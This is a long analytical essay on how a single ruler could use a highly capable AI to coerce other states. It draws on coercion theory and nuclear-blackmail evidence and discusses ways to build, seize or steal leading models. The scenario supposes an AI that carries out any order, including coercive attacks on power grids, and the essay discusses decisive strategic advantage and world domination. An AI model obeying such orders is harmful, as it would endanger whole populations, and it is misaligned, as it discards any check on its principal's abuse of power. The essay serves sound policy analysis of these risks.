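# AI as an instrument of global coercion by a single ruler: how it could work, how it compares with nuclear threats, and what could stop it

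## The scenario and how coercion works

In AI-enabled global coercion, a single ruler uses a highly capable AI to extort concessions from other states. The ruler believes his ends justify any means. He may head an established autocracy or have seized power in a democracy. His AI carries out any order, including orders that human officers and engineers might refuse.

The ruler might, for example, demand that a neighbouring government give up a border province, and threaten to have his AI shut down the country's electricity grid through the winter if it refuses. He sets a deadline of ten days and blacks out one city for an hour to prove his power. The government has to judge whether he would carry out the threat, and whether he would leave the grid alone if it complied. In larger versions, he demands the surrender of a nuclear arsenal, or permanent obedience, and threatens something far worse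 than a blackout.

### Who has voiced the fear

The central term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, whose title refers to AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Bostrom uses the term to mean a lead in technology and other assets large enough for complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, adopts a definition under which the holder gets its way through every form of power and can also keep doing so indefinitely.

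In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that a dictator with superintelligence could impose his will on other countries as well as his own, and that rogue states could use it to threaten annihilation. His main analogy is the 1991 Gulf War. A technological lead of twenty to thirty years let the American-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition dead and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, and would probably be decisive even against nuclear deterrents.

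In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of an AI that outthinks Nobel laureates in most fields and works alone for days or weeks. He finds it hard to see how other countries could defend themselves if one country's military owned it and nobody else had an equivalent. The same AI would also free an autocrat from needing human enforcers at home, so he fears a global totalitarian dictatorship. The Chinese Communist Party concerns him most, but he also lists democracies, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies such as his own. He says he is not claiming that any of this is certain or even likely.

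*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this family of views the dominance doctrine. According to the doctrine, once AI does most of the work of AI research, the leader's advantage compounds. The leader uses that advantage to develop new weapons and defences, then uses them to stop every rival AI programme, by threats or by fighting. Each step in this reasoning is open to challenge. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is technically possible, because its holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent attacker.

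Both sides of this dispute are forecasting the powers of machines that nobody had yet built. They also argue mostly about who would win a fight rather than who would give in to a threat. A country can refuse to give in even when it would lose the fight, as Iraq did in the Gulf War. It let the United Nations deadline of 15 January 1991 for leaving Kuwait pass, and the coalition had to drive its army out.

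### Force, threats and promises

The standard theory of such threats comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He distinguishes taking something by brute force, which requires overcoming the enemy's strength, from coercing the enemy into handing it over, which depends on the enemy's wish to avoid harm. Coercion works best when the coercer holds the violence in reserve, because only harm still to come gives the victim a reason to comply.

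Coercion can also obtain things that force cannot. Schelling's example is the policeman's arm hold. Blows can disable a man, but a painful grip that eases while he cooperates gets him to walk to jail. A ruler might seize a strip of land by force, but he needs people in another country to cooperate if he wants its chip factories to keep running for his benefit or its parliament to pass his laws.

However, coercion only works if a bargain is possible. The coercer must value what the victim can do for him far more than the victim's pain, and the victim must find the concession less bad than the pain. A ruler who simply wants his neighbours destroyed has nothing to offer them in return for complying.

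Coercion covers two kinds of threat. Deterrence aims to stop a state from doing something it has not yet done. Compellence, a term Schelling coined, aims to make a state change what it is doing or give something up. Blackmail between states is compellence, which Schelling explains in *The Art of Commitment* is usually harder than deterrence. A state can deter by laying a minefield and waiting, but to compel, it has to start something and keep it up until the other side acts.

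That is why the ruler in the scenario needs a deadline. Without one, the victim can keep putting off compliance, but the deadline must also leave enough time to comply. He also has to say how much is enough. "Stop where you are" is clear, but "go back" doesn't specify how far. And the pressure must be something he can tolerate applying and can stop. Schelling argues that threatening to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves works badly, because nobody believes the threat until the bomb has exploded and the damage is done.

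Slower pressure avoids part of this difficulty. In June 1945 French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied plans, and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. This gave the French no occasion to fight, and they left because they depended on those supplies.

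A threat's credibility is how likely the target thinks the threatener is to carry it out after a refusal. Schelling observes that nations sometimes bluff, and sometimes make threats sincerely and then change their minds. In a 1959 lecture, Daniel Ellsberg analysed the difficulty of making threats credible. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) models it as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the answer or punish. Punishing usually harms the threatener too, which makes the threat inherently implausible to some degree. Ellsberg lists four remedies. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or seem or actually be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was.

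Retaliation is the most serious of these consequences when the victim has nuclear weapons. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with them after absorbing an attack. A state gets it by keeping some of its weapons where an attacker cannot destroy them all at once, for instance on submarines. The victim then has reason to doubt that the ruler would carry out his threat, because doing so would expose him to retaliation. These weapons do not, however, shield the victim's cities or power stations.

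Assurance, the target's confidence that it will be spared if it complies, gets less attention than credibility but matters as much. The threat "One more step and I shoot" won't stop someone who expects to be shot anyway. In deterrence, the assurance is largely self-confirming, because the enemy stays back each day and nobody fires. Someone who uses a threat to make a victim move back a mile has to promise not to demand a second mile, and Schelling sees little that could demonstrate this in advance except a long record of keeping such promises. Promises also tempt their makers to break them. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes on bargaining, points out that a threat leaves its maker worse off when it fails, while a promise does so when it succeeds.

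Hitler's diplomacy shows that, without assurance, a state that gives in may still be invaded. Schelling quotes Hitler's warning to the Austrian chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, that a single order would sweep away the frontier defences overnight. Schuschnigg gave way in February 1938, and German troops marched in anyway in March. At Munich that September, Britain and France pressed Czechoslovakia into ceding its borderlands. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Ellsberg Weighs Crisis in Berlin*, Ellsberg held that the decision to abandon the country depended on Hitler's determination to carry out his threats. Six months after Munich, Hitler occupied most of what remained of the Czech lands.

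A ruler who accepts no limit on his means has the same problem from the start, because the ruthlessness that makes his threat easier to believe also makes his promise harder to believe. Gaining power may make this worse. Patell and Guest describe a "type shift" problem, in which rivals suspect that even benign intentions will turn aggressive as dominance comes within reach. They have in mind the United States, which would be trying to reassure others, whereas the ruler in this scenario starts with far less trust. AI might conceivably help him make his promise believable. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could let states make binding commitments, which would create new opportunities for both coercive diplomacy and cooperation.

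### When a target gives in

Schelling says that for coercion to work, the target must be better off complying than refusing, given the threatened penalty. This condition can be expressed as a simplified inequality, which is not his. H is the harm the ruler threatens, q is the chance that it follows a refusal, and a is the chance that it comes despite compliance. V is the value of what he demands, and F is the expected loss from the later demands that giving in would invite.

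Refusing costs the target q × H on average. Complying costs it a × H, plus V, plus F. So the target gives in when

(q − a) × H > V + F

Credibility enters through q. Assurance enters twice, because a target that distrusts the ruler will put both a and F high.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that H is 100, q is 0.20, a is 0.05, V is 10 and F is 3. The left side is 15 and the right side is 13, so the target concedes. If a rises to 0.10 and the other values stay the same, the left side drops to 10 and the target refuses. The ruler's weapon is just as destructive and his threat just as believable, but conceding no longer makes the target safe enough to justify the losses it brings. With these figures, the switch comes when a reaches 0.07.

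A more destructive weapon helps the ruler only if q exceeds a. If H were 10,000 and V and F stayed the same, the target would concede as soon as q exceeded a by a little more than one part in a thousand. But if a is at least as high as q, the left side is zero or negative, and no amount of harm will produce a concession. V also tends to grow with the ruler's ambition. A state might agree to give up a province, but if it gives up its means of defence, it also loses its power to refuse the next demand, so V and F rise together.

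The inequality simplifies how real governments decide by treating each as a single actor that weighs averages. It leaves out pride, domestic politics and the option of striking the ruler before his deadline. It also assumes that a target that refuses keeps what the ruler demanded, although he might then take it by force. Ellsberg similarly thought that successful blackmail could not be reduced to logic, because the payoffs are people's subjective estimates and influencing them is an art.

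### Three versions and four steps

The capability the ruler needs depends on how much he wants. The least ambitious form of coercion is to extort one weaker state that has no nuclear weapons and no ally certain to fight for it. He can do this without a decisive strategic advantage if he can threaten a harm the state cannot prevent and his demand is small enough that the state would rather comply than suffer the harm.

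An ultimatum to nuclear powers is a much larger undertaking, because they can destroy the ruler's country in return. He must either take away their second-strike capability or convince them that he would risk retaliation.

The dominance doctrine describes lasting rule over the world. Bostrom calls the resulting order a singleton, a world with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. This version requires a decisive strategic advantage by definition. The EA Forum glossary entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than a threat of destruction, since the dominator may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* treats the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as a theoretical opportunity to create a singleton, which the United States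 did not take. Schelling's point about timing matters most for this version. When compliance has to continue for years, the coercer needs hostages, guarantees or a threat he can repeat, and a world ruler would need a threat he could repeat indefinitely.

Every version requires the same four steps, and the attempt fails if any one of them fails. The requirements for each step vary a good deal.

| Step | One weaker state | Nuclear powers | Lasting rule over the world |
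|---|---|---|---|
| Gain command of the AI | An AI that can beat one country's defences | An AI well ahead of those the targets have | The leading AI, with no rival able to catch up |
| Hold serious harm over others | Enough to outweigh a limited concession | Enough to outweigh a great power's core security | Over all states at once, for as long as the rule lasts |
| Escape retaliation | Keep the victim's friends out of it | Disable the second strike, or make the targets afraid to use it | Leave nobody able to retaliate, now or later |
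| Be believed | The victim expects him to act if it refuses and to stop if it pays | The targets expect him to act in spite of their weapons | Everyone expects obedience to go on buying safety |

The steps can also work against one another. The one-hour blackout that proves the ruler's power also shows the victim's engineers which systems to repair and warns every other government of what he can do.

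## What nuclear threats have won and failed to win

Since 1945, some governments have had nuclear weapons, which can destroy another country's cities within hours, and a few have tried to extract concessions with them. This history is the closest existing test of what the ruler in the scenario would attempt. Political scientists draw opposite conclusions from it, largely because they disagree about which events to count.

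### Counting the threats

The broadest evidence comes from *Standoffs*, a chapter of Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017). The chapter uses Sechser's dataset of compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. In each episode, one state demanded that another make a material change to the status quo and threatened, in words or by moving troops, to use military force if it refused. Sechser left out raids, clashes and wars in which nobody made such a demand, as well as demands between states already at war. The dataset has 210 episodes, which contain 242 pairs of challenger and target because several states sometimes joined in one demand.

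About a fifth of the challengers had nuclear weapons. The others provide a baseline for judging whether the nuclear challengers' success rate was high or low. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (George Perkovich, 2017) compares the non-nuclear challengers to the placebo group in a drug trial.

A threat counts as successful only if the target voluntarily met every demand without the challenger having to use force. By this standard, the ultimatum to Iraq before the Gulf War failed, although the coalition won the war. Just over 30 per cent of all the threats succeeded.

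| Comparison | Success rate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed challengers, raw figures | 20% | 32% for challengers without nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear-armed challengers facing a target without nuclear weapons, raw figures | 16% | 33% for all other threats |
| Nuclear-armed challengers, other factors held constant | 29% | 41% for challengers without nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear-armed challengers facing a target without nuclear weapons, other factors held constant | 24% | 40% for challengers without nuclear weapons facing such a target |

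The factors held constant include the balance of conventional forces, the two countries' history of conflict, the stakes, and whether the challenger made a show of force.

Sechser and Fuhrmann do not conclude from the lower success rate of nuclear challengers in the table that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. Once they hold the other factors constant, the challenger's nuclear status is no longer statistically significant, so the remaining gap could be chance. They also found no advantage from nuclear weapons when they reran the analysis with the number of warheads, the challenger's lead over the target and the ratio between their arsenals. The same was true when they loosened the definition of success to allow fewer than 100 deaths or partial compliance, and when they left out everything before 1945.

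A separate test covered 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, whether or not anyone had made an open threat. Perkovich reports that nuclear-armed states won territorial concessions 35 per cent of the time, and other states 36 per cent.

Reviewers have misreported some of these numbers. Perkovich gives 33 per cent as the success rate of states without nuclear weapons, as does Nina Tannenwald, a scholar of the taboo on nuclear use, in *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), a published exchange about the book. In the chapter, the figure covers every threat made without a nuclear monopoly over the target, including threats by one nuclear power against another. Tannenwald also puts nuclear-armed states' successes at just under 5 per cent, but that is ten successes out of all 210 threats, most of which came from states without nuclear weapons.

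Joe Petrucelli's review of *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* in Strategic Studies Quarterly contains a larger mistake, the claim that explicit nuclear threats succeeded in 10 of 19 cases. The 19 are the crises that Sechser and Fuhrmann study in depth. Nine are clear failures, which they describe in *Brinkmanship Busts* (2017). Many people regard the other ten as successes, but Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude that none offers unequivocal evidence that nuclear coercion worked.

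Even the ten successes in the larger dataset come from only seven episodes, because some episodes are counted more than once. For example, the United States, Britain and France jointly demanded in 1994 that the Bosnian Serbs pull their heavy guns back from Sarajevo, and the dataset counts this as three successes. In five of the seven episodes, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no nuclear threat, even an implied one.

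### Why so destructive a weapon gives so little leverage

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013), the article that preceded the book, argues that threats work better under two conditions, neither of which nuclear weapons meet: the challenger can credibly threaten to seize the thing in dispute, and carrying out the threat would do the challenger little harm.

Nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing things because they destroy whatever they hit. A nuclear strike could kill the troops defending a city, but it could also ruin the city. It could not have freed the American hostages in Tehran in 1979 or found Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan in 2001. Where force could achieve the goal, the nuclear power usually had conventional forces better suited to it. Britain did not need an atomic bomb to defeat Egyptian units near the Suez Canal in 1956. A government that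 has already decided to defy an approaching army has little reason to yield to a nuclear threat that probably won't be carried out.

Punishing a country with nuclear weapons would also harm the state that used them. A state that used one to win a concession could expect sanctions, isolation and new alliances against it, and other countries might hurry to build bombs of their own. Survival might justify accepting those consequences, but a coercer is normally demanding something it has lived without for years. Neither the challenger's survival nor its government's was at stake in any of the 41 failures that Sechser and Fuhrmann list.

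For nuclear threats, the harm H in the previous section's inequality is enormous, but q, the chance that the harm follows a refusal, is close to zero, even when the target cannot retaliate in kind. The 16 per cent success rate comes entirely from cases where the target could not do so, so a ruler who no longer feared nuclear retaliation would still have to make people believe his threats.

Schelling's answer to the credibility problem was brinkmanship. A state that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still take steps, such as putting its forces on alert, that raise the chance of one starting by accident. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that leaders dislike giving up control and seldom do it. Nuclear-armed challengers made some show of force in 78 per cent of their crises, compared with 74 per cent for other challengers, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

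### The case for nuclear leverage

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2013) argues that the side with more nuclear weapons has the advantage in a crisis because it would suffer less in a nuclear war. To simplify his reasoning, suppose each side stands firm as long as the risk of war multiplied by the damage it would suffer stays below the value of the prize. If the prize is worth 10 to both sides, and war would mean a loss of 100 for the stronger side and 200 for the weaker, then the stronger side can accept a risk of up to 10 per cent, while the weaker side has to back down at 5 per cent.

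Kroenig thinks this holds even when both sides have a second-strike capability. The political scientists Alexander Downes and Charles Glaser disagree in *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024). They argue that once each side can destroy what the other values most, extra warheads hardly change how much either would suffer. If war would do 1,000 units of damage to one side and 1,010 to the other, they can bear almost the same risk.

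Kroenig studied 52 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents in 20 crises, using the International Crisis Behavior dataset, an established catalogue. The side with the larger arsenal won more often. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal had used the same dataset in 2009 to study 79 pairs in which at least one state had nuclear weapons. According to Downes and Glaser's summary, Beardsley and Asal found that states with a nuclear monopoly were more likely to prevail, and that the advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had nuclear weapons.

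Kroenig also criticises the dataset of threats. He calls its results "nothing short of bizarre", arguing that a new measure should broadly agree with established ones. In the main table of the 2013 article, only a show of force consistently predicts whether a threat will succeed, while nuclear weapons, conventional strength and the stakes do not. In the online appendix, he counts ten of 29 statistical models in which having nuclear weapons significantly lowered a challenger's chance of success, and seven in which conventional superiority did. He concludes that Sechser's coding must favour weak states. A reader who checked the appendix replied that conventional strength passed the usual 95 per cent threshold for statistical significance in only one of 69 models.

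Sechser and Fuhrmann raise an equally serious objection to the crisis data. By one count, about 85 per cent of the observations contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers flew in American aircraft to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The data list this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States had demanded nothing of the Soviet Union. They also include wins by force as crisis victories, so the Gulf War counts as a success. In their reply to Kroenig on the blog Duck of Minerva, Sechser and Fuhrmann point to American threats that failed against Panama, Iraq, Afghanistan and Serbia, all far weaker states without nuclear weapons.

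The two findings may be compatible. A 2014 comment from the think tank CNAS points out that superiority could still matter in a crisis between two nuclear powers, where the danger of nuclear use is greater, even if nuclear weapons are poor tools of coercion in general. For a ruler who wants to extort concessions, though, evidence about threats is more relevant than evidence about who won a crisis.

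Beardsley argued in the 2020 exchange that failing to find an effect does not show that there is none. He also noted that states choose whether to build nuclear weapons, and those that do may be unusually ambitious or may have struggled to get their way before. If so, their poor record reflects the kind of state they are. Sechser and Fuhrmann reply that China and North Korea seem to have sought the bomb because they feared nuclear blackmail, and that China did not begin a campaign of coercion after its first test in 1964. They agree that the question needs more research.

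### Concessions nobody records

All these percentages cover only open threats and crises. If some governments give way before anyone threatens them, their concessions are missing from the data, a distortion known as a selection effect.

An invented example shows how far success rates for open threats could mislead. A nuclear-armed state wants something from each of a hundred neighbours. Sixty yield at a hint, and eight of the other 40 give in after an open threat. A state without nuclear weapons wants the same thing from a hundred neighbours of its own. Only 25 yield at a hint, and 24 of the other 75 give in after an open threat. A researcher who counts only open threats will record a success rate of 20 per cent for the nuclear state and 32 per cent for the other, the same rates as in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data. Yet the nuclear state got its way 68 times and the other state 49.

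The bias can also make nuclear threats look more effective than they are. A government may make no threat when it expects a refusal, so that the threats on record are mostly ones it thought would work. If well-armed states mainly enter crises that they would win for other reasons, nuclear superiority will correlate with victory even if the extra warheads made no difference, which would undermine Kroenig's result.

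Sechser and Fuhrmann ran several checks. If nuclear powers were picking harder fights, their demands should have been weightier, but 51 per cent concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 per cent for other challengers. A statistical model that estimates both whether a state makes a threat and whether the threat succeeds gave much the same result as before. They also looked at disputes in which one side acquired nuclear weapons partway through. These disputes were already on record, so a quiet concession to the new nuclear power would have shown up. They admit that no single check is conclusive.

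Downes and Glaser doubt that many concessions are hidden. They argue that nobody expects a nuclear threat over a small matter, so a government that gave way in advance would be giving up something big enough for historians to notice. It would also do better to wait, because the threat might never come and it could still concede if it did. They know of no government that gave way in advance. But their argument assumes that the nuclear state respects the taboo on using nuclear weapons. If a ruler's neighbours thought him capable of anything, they might well make small concessions before he asked.

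### Ten nuclear threats

Downes and Glaser argue that both sides have a more basic problem, because the large studies mostly test whether *having* nuclear weapons helps a state win, and few of the cases involved a nuclear threat. They find such a threat in only six of the 50 pairs with a nuclear-armed challenger in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, and in 17 per cent of Kroenig's.

They looked instead for demands that a state had backed with an open or implied threat to use nuclear weapons, and found ten since 1945, in nine crises. Three plausibly succeeded, so they put the success rate at 30 per cent. With so few cases, judging one demand differently would change the rate by ten percentage points.

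*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, published in 2026, is mainly about when such threats work. Like an earlier version, it distinguishes threats the target expects from those that come as a surprise, and it explains the difference by selection. A government that sees a nuclear threat coming can back out early, so those still in the crisis when the threat arrives are determined or well armed. The two sides are then evenly matched, and the signals they send during the crisis decide the result, which nobody can predict from their arsenals or interests. If the threat is a surprise, the target can't back out beforehand, and a large nuclear advantage should help the coercer.

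**Japan, 1945.** The first case of nuclear coercion was also the most complete surprise. In July the Allies demanded Japan's unconditional surrender. On 6 August an American bomber destroyed Hiroshima, killing at least 70,000 people in the initial blast, and President Truman threatened further attacks unless Japan accepted the Allied terms. Nobody doubted the threat, because the United States had just destroyed a city. By the next day, most of the Japanese cabinet understood that other cities might follow, but the cabinet stayed divided until Emperor Hirohito intervened. Japan surrendered on 15 August. The Soviet Union had invaded Manchuria on 9 August, the day of the second bomb, and historians still argue over whether the bombs or the invasion mattered more.

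**The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949.** For the next four years, only America had the bomb. Bernard Baruch, who advised Truman on atomic questions, believed that America could get whatever it insisted on, but it hardly tried to use this advantage. Sechser and Fuhrmann's lists of threats by nuclear-armed states include no American threat before 1961. Truman later suggested in his memoirs that a threat to use the bomb had driven Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946, but Perkovich notes that he never made such a threat.

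The Soviet Union took risks despite the American nuclear monopoly, blockading West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949. The United States supplied the city by air, and Downes and Glaser classify its nuclear signals in that crisis as deterrence. The United States may have held back because its stockpile was small at first, the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe, and Americans had little appetite for another war. It made no serious attempt to coerce, so the period is weak evidence that a monopoly cannot coerce, though it is better evidence that merely having one does not make other countries obey.

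**Korea, 1953.** The United States wanted China and North Korea to accept its terms for an armistice, and they signed one in July. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, later credited nuclear warnings they said they had passed to Beijing. Downes and Glaser found no convincing evidence that a warning went through any of the supposed channels, and they exclude the case because they see no nuclear threat in it. Other explanations for the armistice include Stalin's death that March and the war's heavy toll on China. Eisenhower and Dulles also had an interest in claiming that their warnings had worked.

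In late October 1956, Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt to reverse its nationalisation of the Suez Canal. On 5 November the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, demanded that they stop. In his letter to London he asked what position Britain would be in if stronger states attacked it with "rocket weapons", and he sent a similar letter to Paris. Britain and France called off the operation, so Sechser and Fuhrmann count two Soviet successes in their dataset. Downes and Glaser count the episode as a failure. Soviet forces could not yet reach either country with nuclear weapons, the letters were a bluff, and the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, does not seem to have been very worried. Scholars almost unanimously attribute the retreat to economic pressure from the United States.

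**Cuba, 1962.** Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought he could install nuclear missiles in Cuba before the United States found out. When it did, President Kennedy demanded their removal, blockaded the island, prepared an invasion and put American nuclear forces on their second-highest level of alert. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

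The alert had less effect than is commonly believed, since Khrushchev had already decided on 25 October to withdraw the missiles, before he heard of it. He expected an invasion and believed that a war over Cuba would turn nuclear. After learning of the alert, he offered to remove the missiles in return only for a promise not to invade. The next day, when the Americans still had not attacked, he also demanded the removal of the missiles in Turkey. Both leaders feared a war that neither could control, and that fear led both to make concessions. Beardsley points out that the Soviet Union could just as well be called the challenger, and a successful one.

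**China, 1969.** In March Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed border island, and Moscow demanded that Beijing return to talks about the frontier. In June Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites. Mao ignored them. In August Soviet diplomats began asking other governments, including the American one, how they would react to a strike on those sites. On 27 August the head of the CIA told reporters about these inquiries, and the same day the Chinese leadership ordered preparations to evacuate the big cities. By 7 October it had agreed to talks without preconditions.

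Downes and Glaser count the June threat as a failure and the August one as a success. The military exercise in June had been easy to dismiss, but in August Moscow sounded out other governments about an attack, which made it appear to be planning one. China may also have had another reason to talk. Beijing had heard through Romania that Washington wanted better relations, and it may have expected talks with Moscow to help. China conceded nothing once the talks began, and Sechser and Fuhrmann call the success "a feeble one".

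**Vietnam, 1969.** President Nixon warned the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, of drastic measures unless peace talks made progress by 1 November. Ho rebuffed him. From 13 to 30 October Nixon put nuclear forces on alert around the world, including armed bombers that circled over the polar ice, hoping to alarm the Soviet Union into putting pressure on Hanoi. No settlement followed. Nixon wanted Moscow to notice the alert without the American public finding out, so he kept it too small to be convincing. Nobody told the Soviet leaders what he wanted them to do, and they could have taken the alert for a warning about their quarrel with China. The failure therefore shows little about how they would have responded to a clear threat.

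**Ukraine since 2022.** Three days after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin announced a heightened alert for Russia's nuclear forces. Many more warnings followed, and German researchers' index of the statements and the international responses up to June 2023 runs to 257 pages, according to Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*. Russia mainly demanded that Western states stay out, which Doreen Horschig (2025), in *On The Horizon*, describes as an attempt to deter support for Kyiv. Once the weapons were flowing, Russia was also trying to compel Western states to stop the deliveries.

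Western governments sent Ukraine arms and money but no armies. Some commentators think Russia's nuclear threats were a bluff that kept the West from helping Ukraine win, while others worry that too little caution could lead to nuclear war. It is hard to tell how much the nuclear warnings contributed to Western restraint, because NATO governments also had reason to avoid fighting Russia's conventional forces. Perkovich argues that loose talk about nuclear threats makes them more frightening than they need to be.

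Ukraine itself did not give in to Russia's nuclear threats. According to *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay republished by Kritik Bakis, it even attacked Russian nuclear forces, although Moscow had long insisted that such an attack could bring a nuclear response. In November 2025, Christopher Chyba wrote in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* that Ukraine remained unconquered and nuclear weapons unused. Downes and Glaser, writing in 2024, did not rule out that a direct nuclear ultimatum might win limited concessions from Kyiv if Russia were losing. They thought much would depend on whether Russia visibly prepared to launch.

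### What to expect of a new weapon

On this record, a ruler who acquired a new means of harming other countries should expect most of his demands to fail. Open threats of force have succeeded a little less than a third of the time, and nuclear threats have succeeded about as often by Downes and Glaser's generous count. Apart from Japan's surrender, which came at the end of a lost war, the successes were also modest. They brought a return to talks, the removal of newly installed missiles, and the withdrawal of some guns. No nuclear-armed state on Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of successes gained any of the target's own territory.

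An AI weapon's value for coercion would depend less on how much harm it could do than on whether it could seize what the ruler demanded and how much he would lose by using it. A tool that could disable a country's defences and leave its factories standing would avoid the main drawbacks of nuclear weapons. It would be more like a strong conventional army, which would make threats to use it more believable. But states without nuclear weapons had to rely on conventional force for all their threats, and two thirds of those threats failed.

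Sechser and Fuhrmann say nuclear blackmail might work in future if the coercer lacks adequate conventional forces, if its most vital interests are at stake, or if leaders no longer expect an international backlash. The unscrupulous ruler comes closest to the third condition, since he may not care about a backlash even if he expects one. In the 2020 exchange, the political scientist Dan Reiter argues that nuclear threats are most credible when they demand a return to the status quo, such as a demand that an aggressor hand back land it has just seized. A ruler who extorts new concessions is trying to overturn the status quo, so the stakes favor his victims, who are defending what they already have.

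Surprise should help the ruler once. A government that did not know about his weapon may have chosen to defy him based on a balance of power that no longer exists, much as Japan's did. After the first use, every other government can take the weapon into account. Some will avoid quarrels with him or quietly meet small demands, and those that still resist will be the hardest to coerce. He would also have to attach each signal to a clear demand, which Nixon failed to do.

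Neither the ruler nor his victims would know any of this from experience. Petrucelli warns that the period when new nuclear powers are learning the limits of their weapons can be dangerous, and Perkovich doubts that past failures would stop a leader who believes his own crisis is different. A failed threat can also end in war, as it did when Egypt refused the British and French ultimatum over Suez.

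## How a ruler could gain command of the leading AI

To threaten other countries with AI, a ruler needs a trained model and enough compute, the specialised chips and data centres that AI runs on. A model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them like any other computer file, but chips are harder to move. If the ruler had the weights but few chips, he could run only a few copies of the model. He would have to train his own model if he had only the chips.

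### Building, seizing, stealing or downloading a model

A head of state could order his government to build the AI. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of cognitive work. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the idea that AGI was imminent and would give lasting dominance to whoever got it first had become popular in US policy circles after ChatGPT's release.

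A single state project would put the researchers, the chips and the model under one chain of command, with the ruler at the top. But few governments could afford a project that led the field. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the US government spent about $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Not all governments put AGI first, either. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) concludes that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese developers as it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so.

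Taking over companies that already have a leading model would be cheaper than building one. A Chinese leader might not need to confiscate anything. Segal writes that the Communist Party already commands the country's technology firms, although their interests and the state's sometimes diverge. In the United States, the balance between companies and the state is unsettled, and a company can evidently resist the government but may be punished for it. Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, apparently to punish it and intimidate others, while American forces were using its model, Claude, in operations in Iran.

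Some Americans want the state to go further and nationalise the AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that the technology is too dangerous to leave to "oligarchs". Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), mocks the American right for giving the federal government stakes in private companies. Adam Thierer argues against state control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A legislature might nationalise the companies for good reasons and still leave them under the control of a later leader who accepts no limits.

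A ruler who seized only the AI laboratories would gain few of the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, an AI research organisation. Most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other users, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The ruler would also have to take over the cloud companies, and his police could not seize their data centres in other countries.

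A ruler could steal a model developed in another country, which would spare him the cost of training one. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, calls it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China builds it first.

But a ruler who steals the leading model only catches up with its owner, who still has the original. He also needs the chips to run it, and he falls behind again when the owner trains something better, unless he can steal that too. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If those analysts are right, a ruler who had the best model could not count on keeping it to himself.

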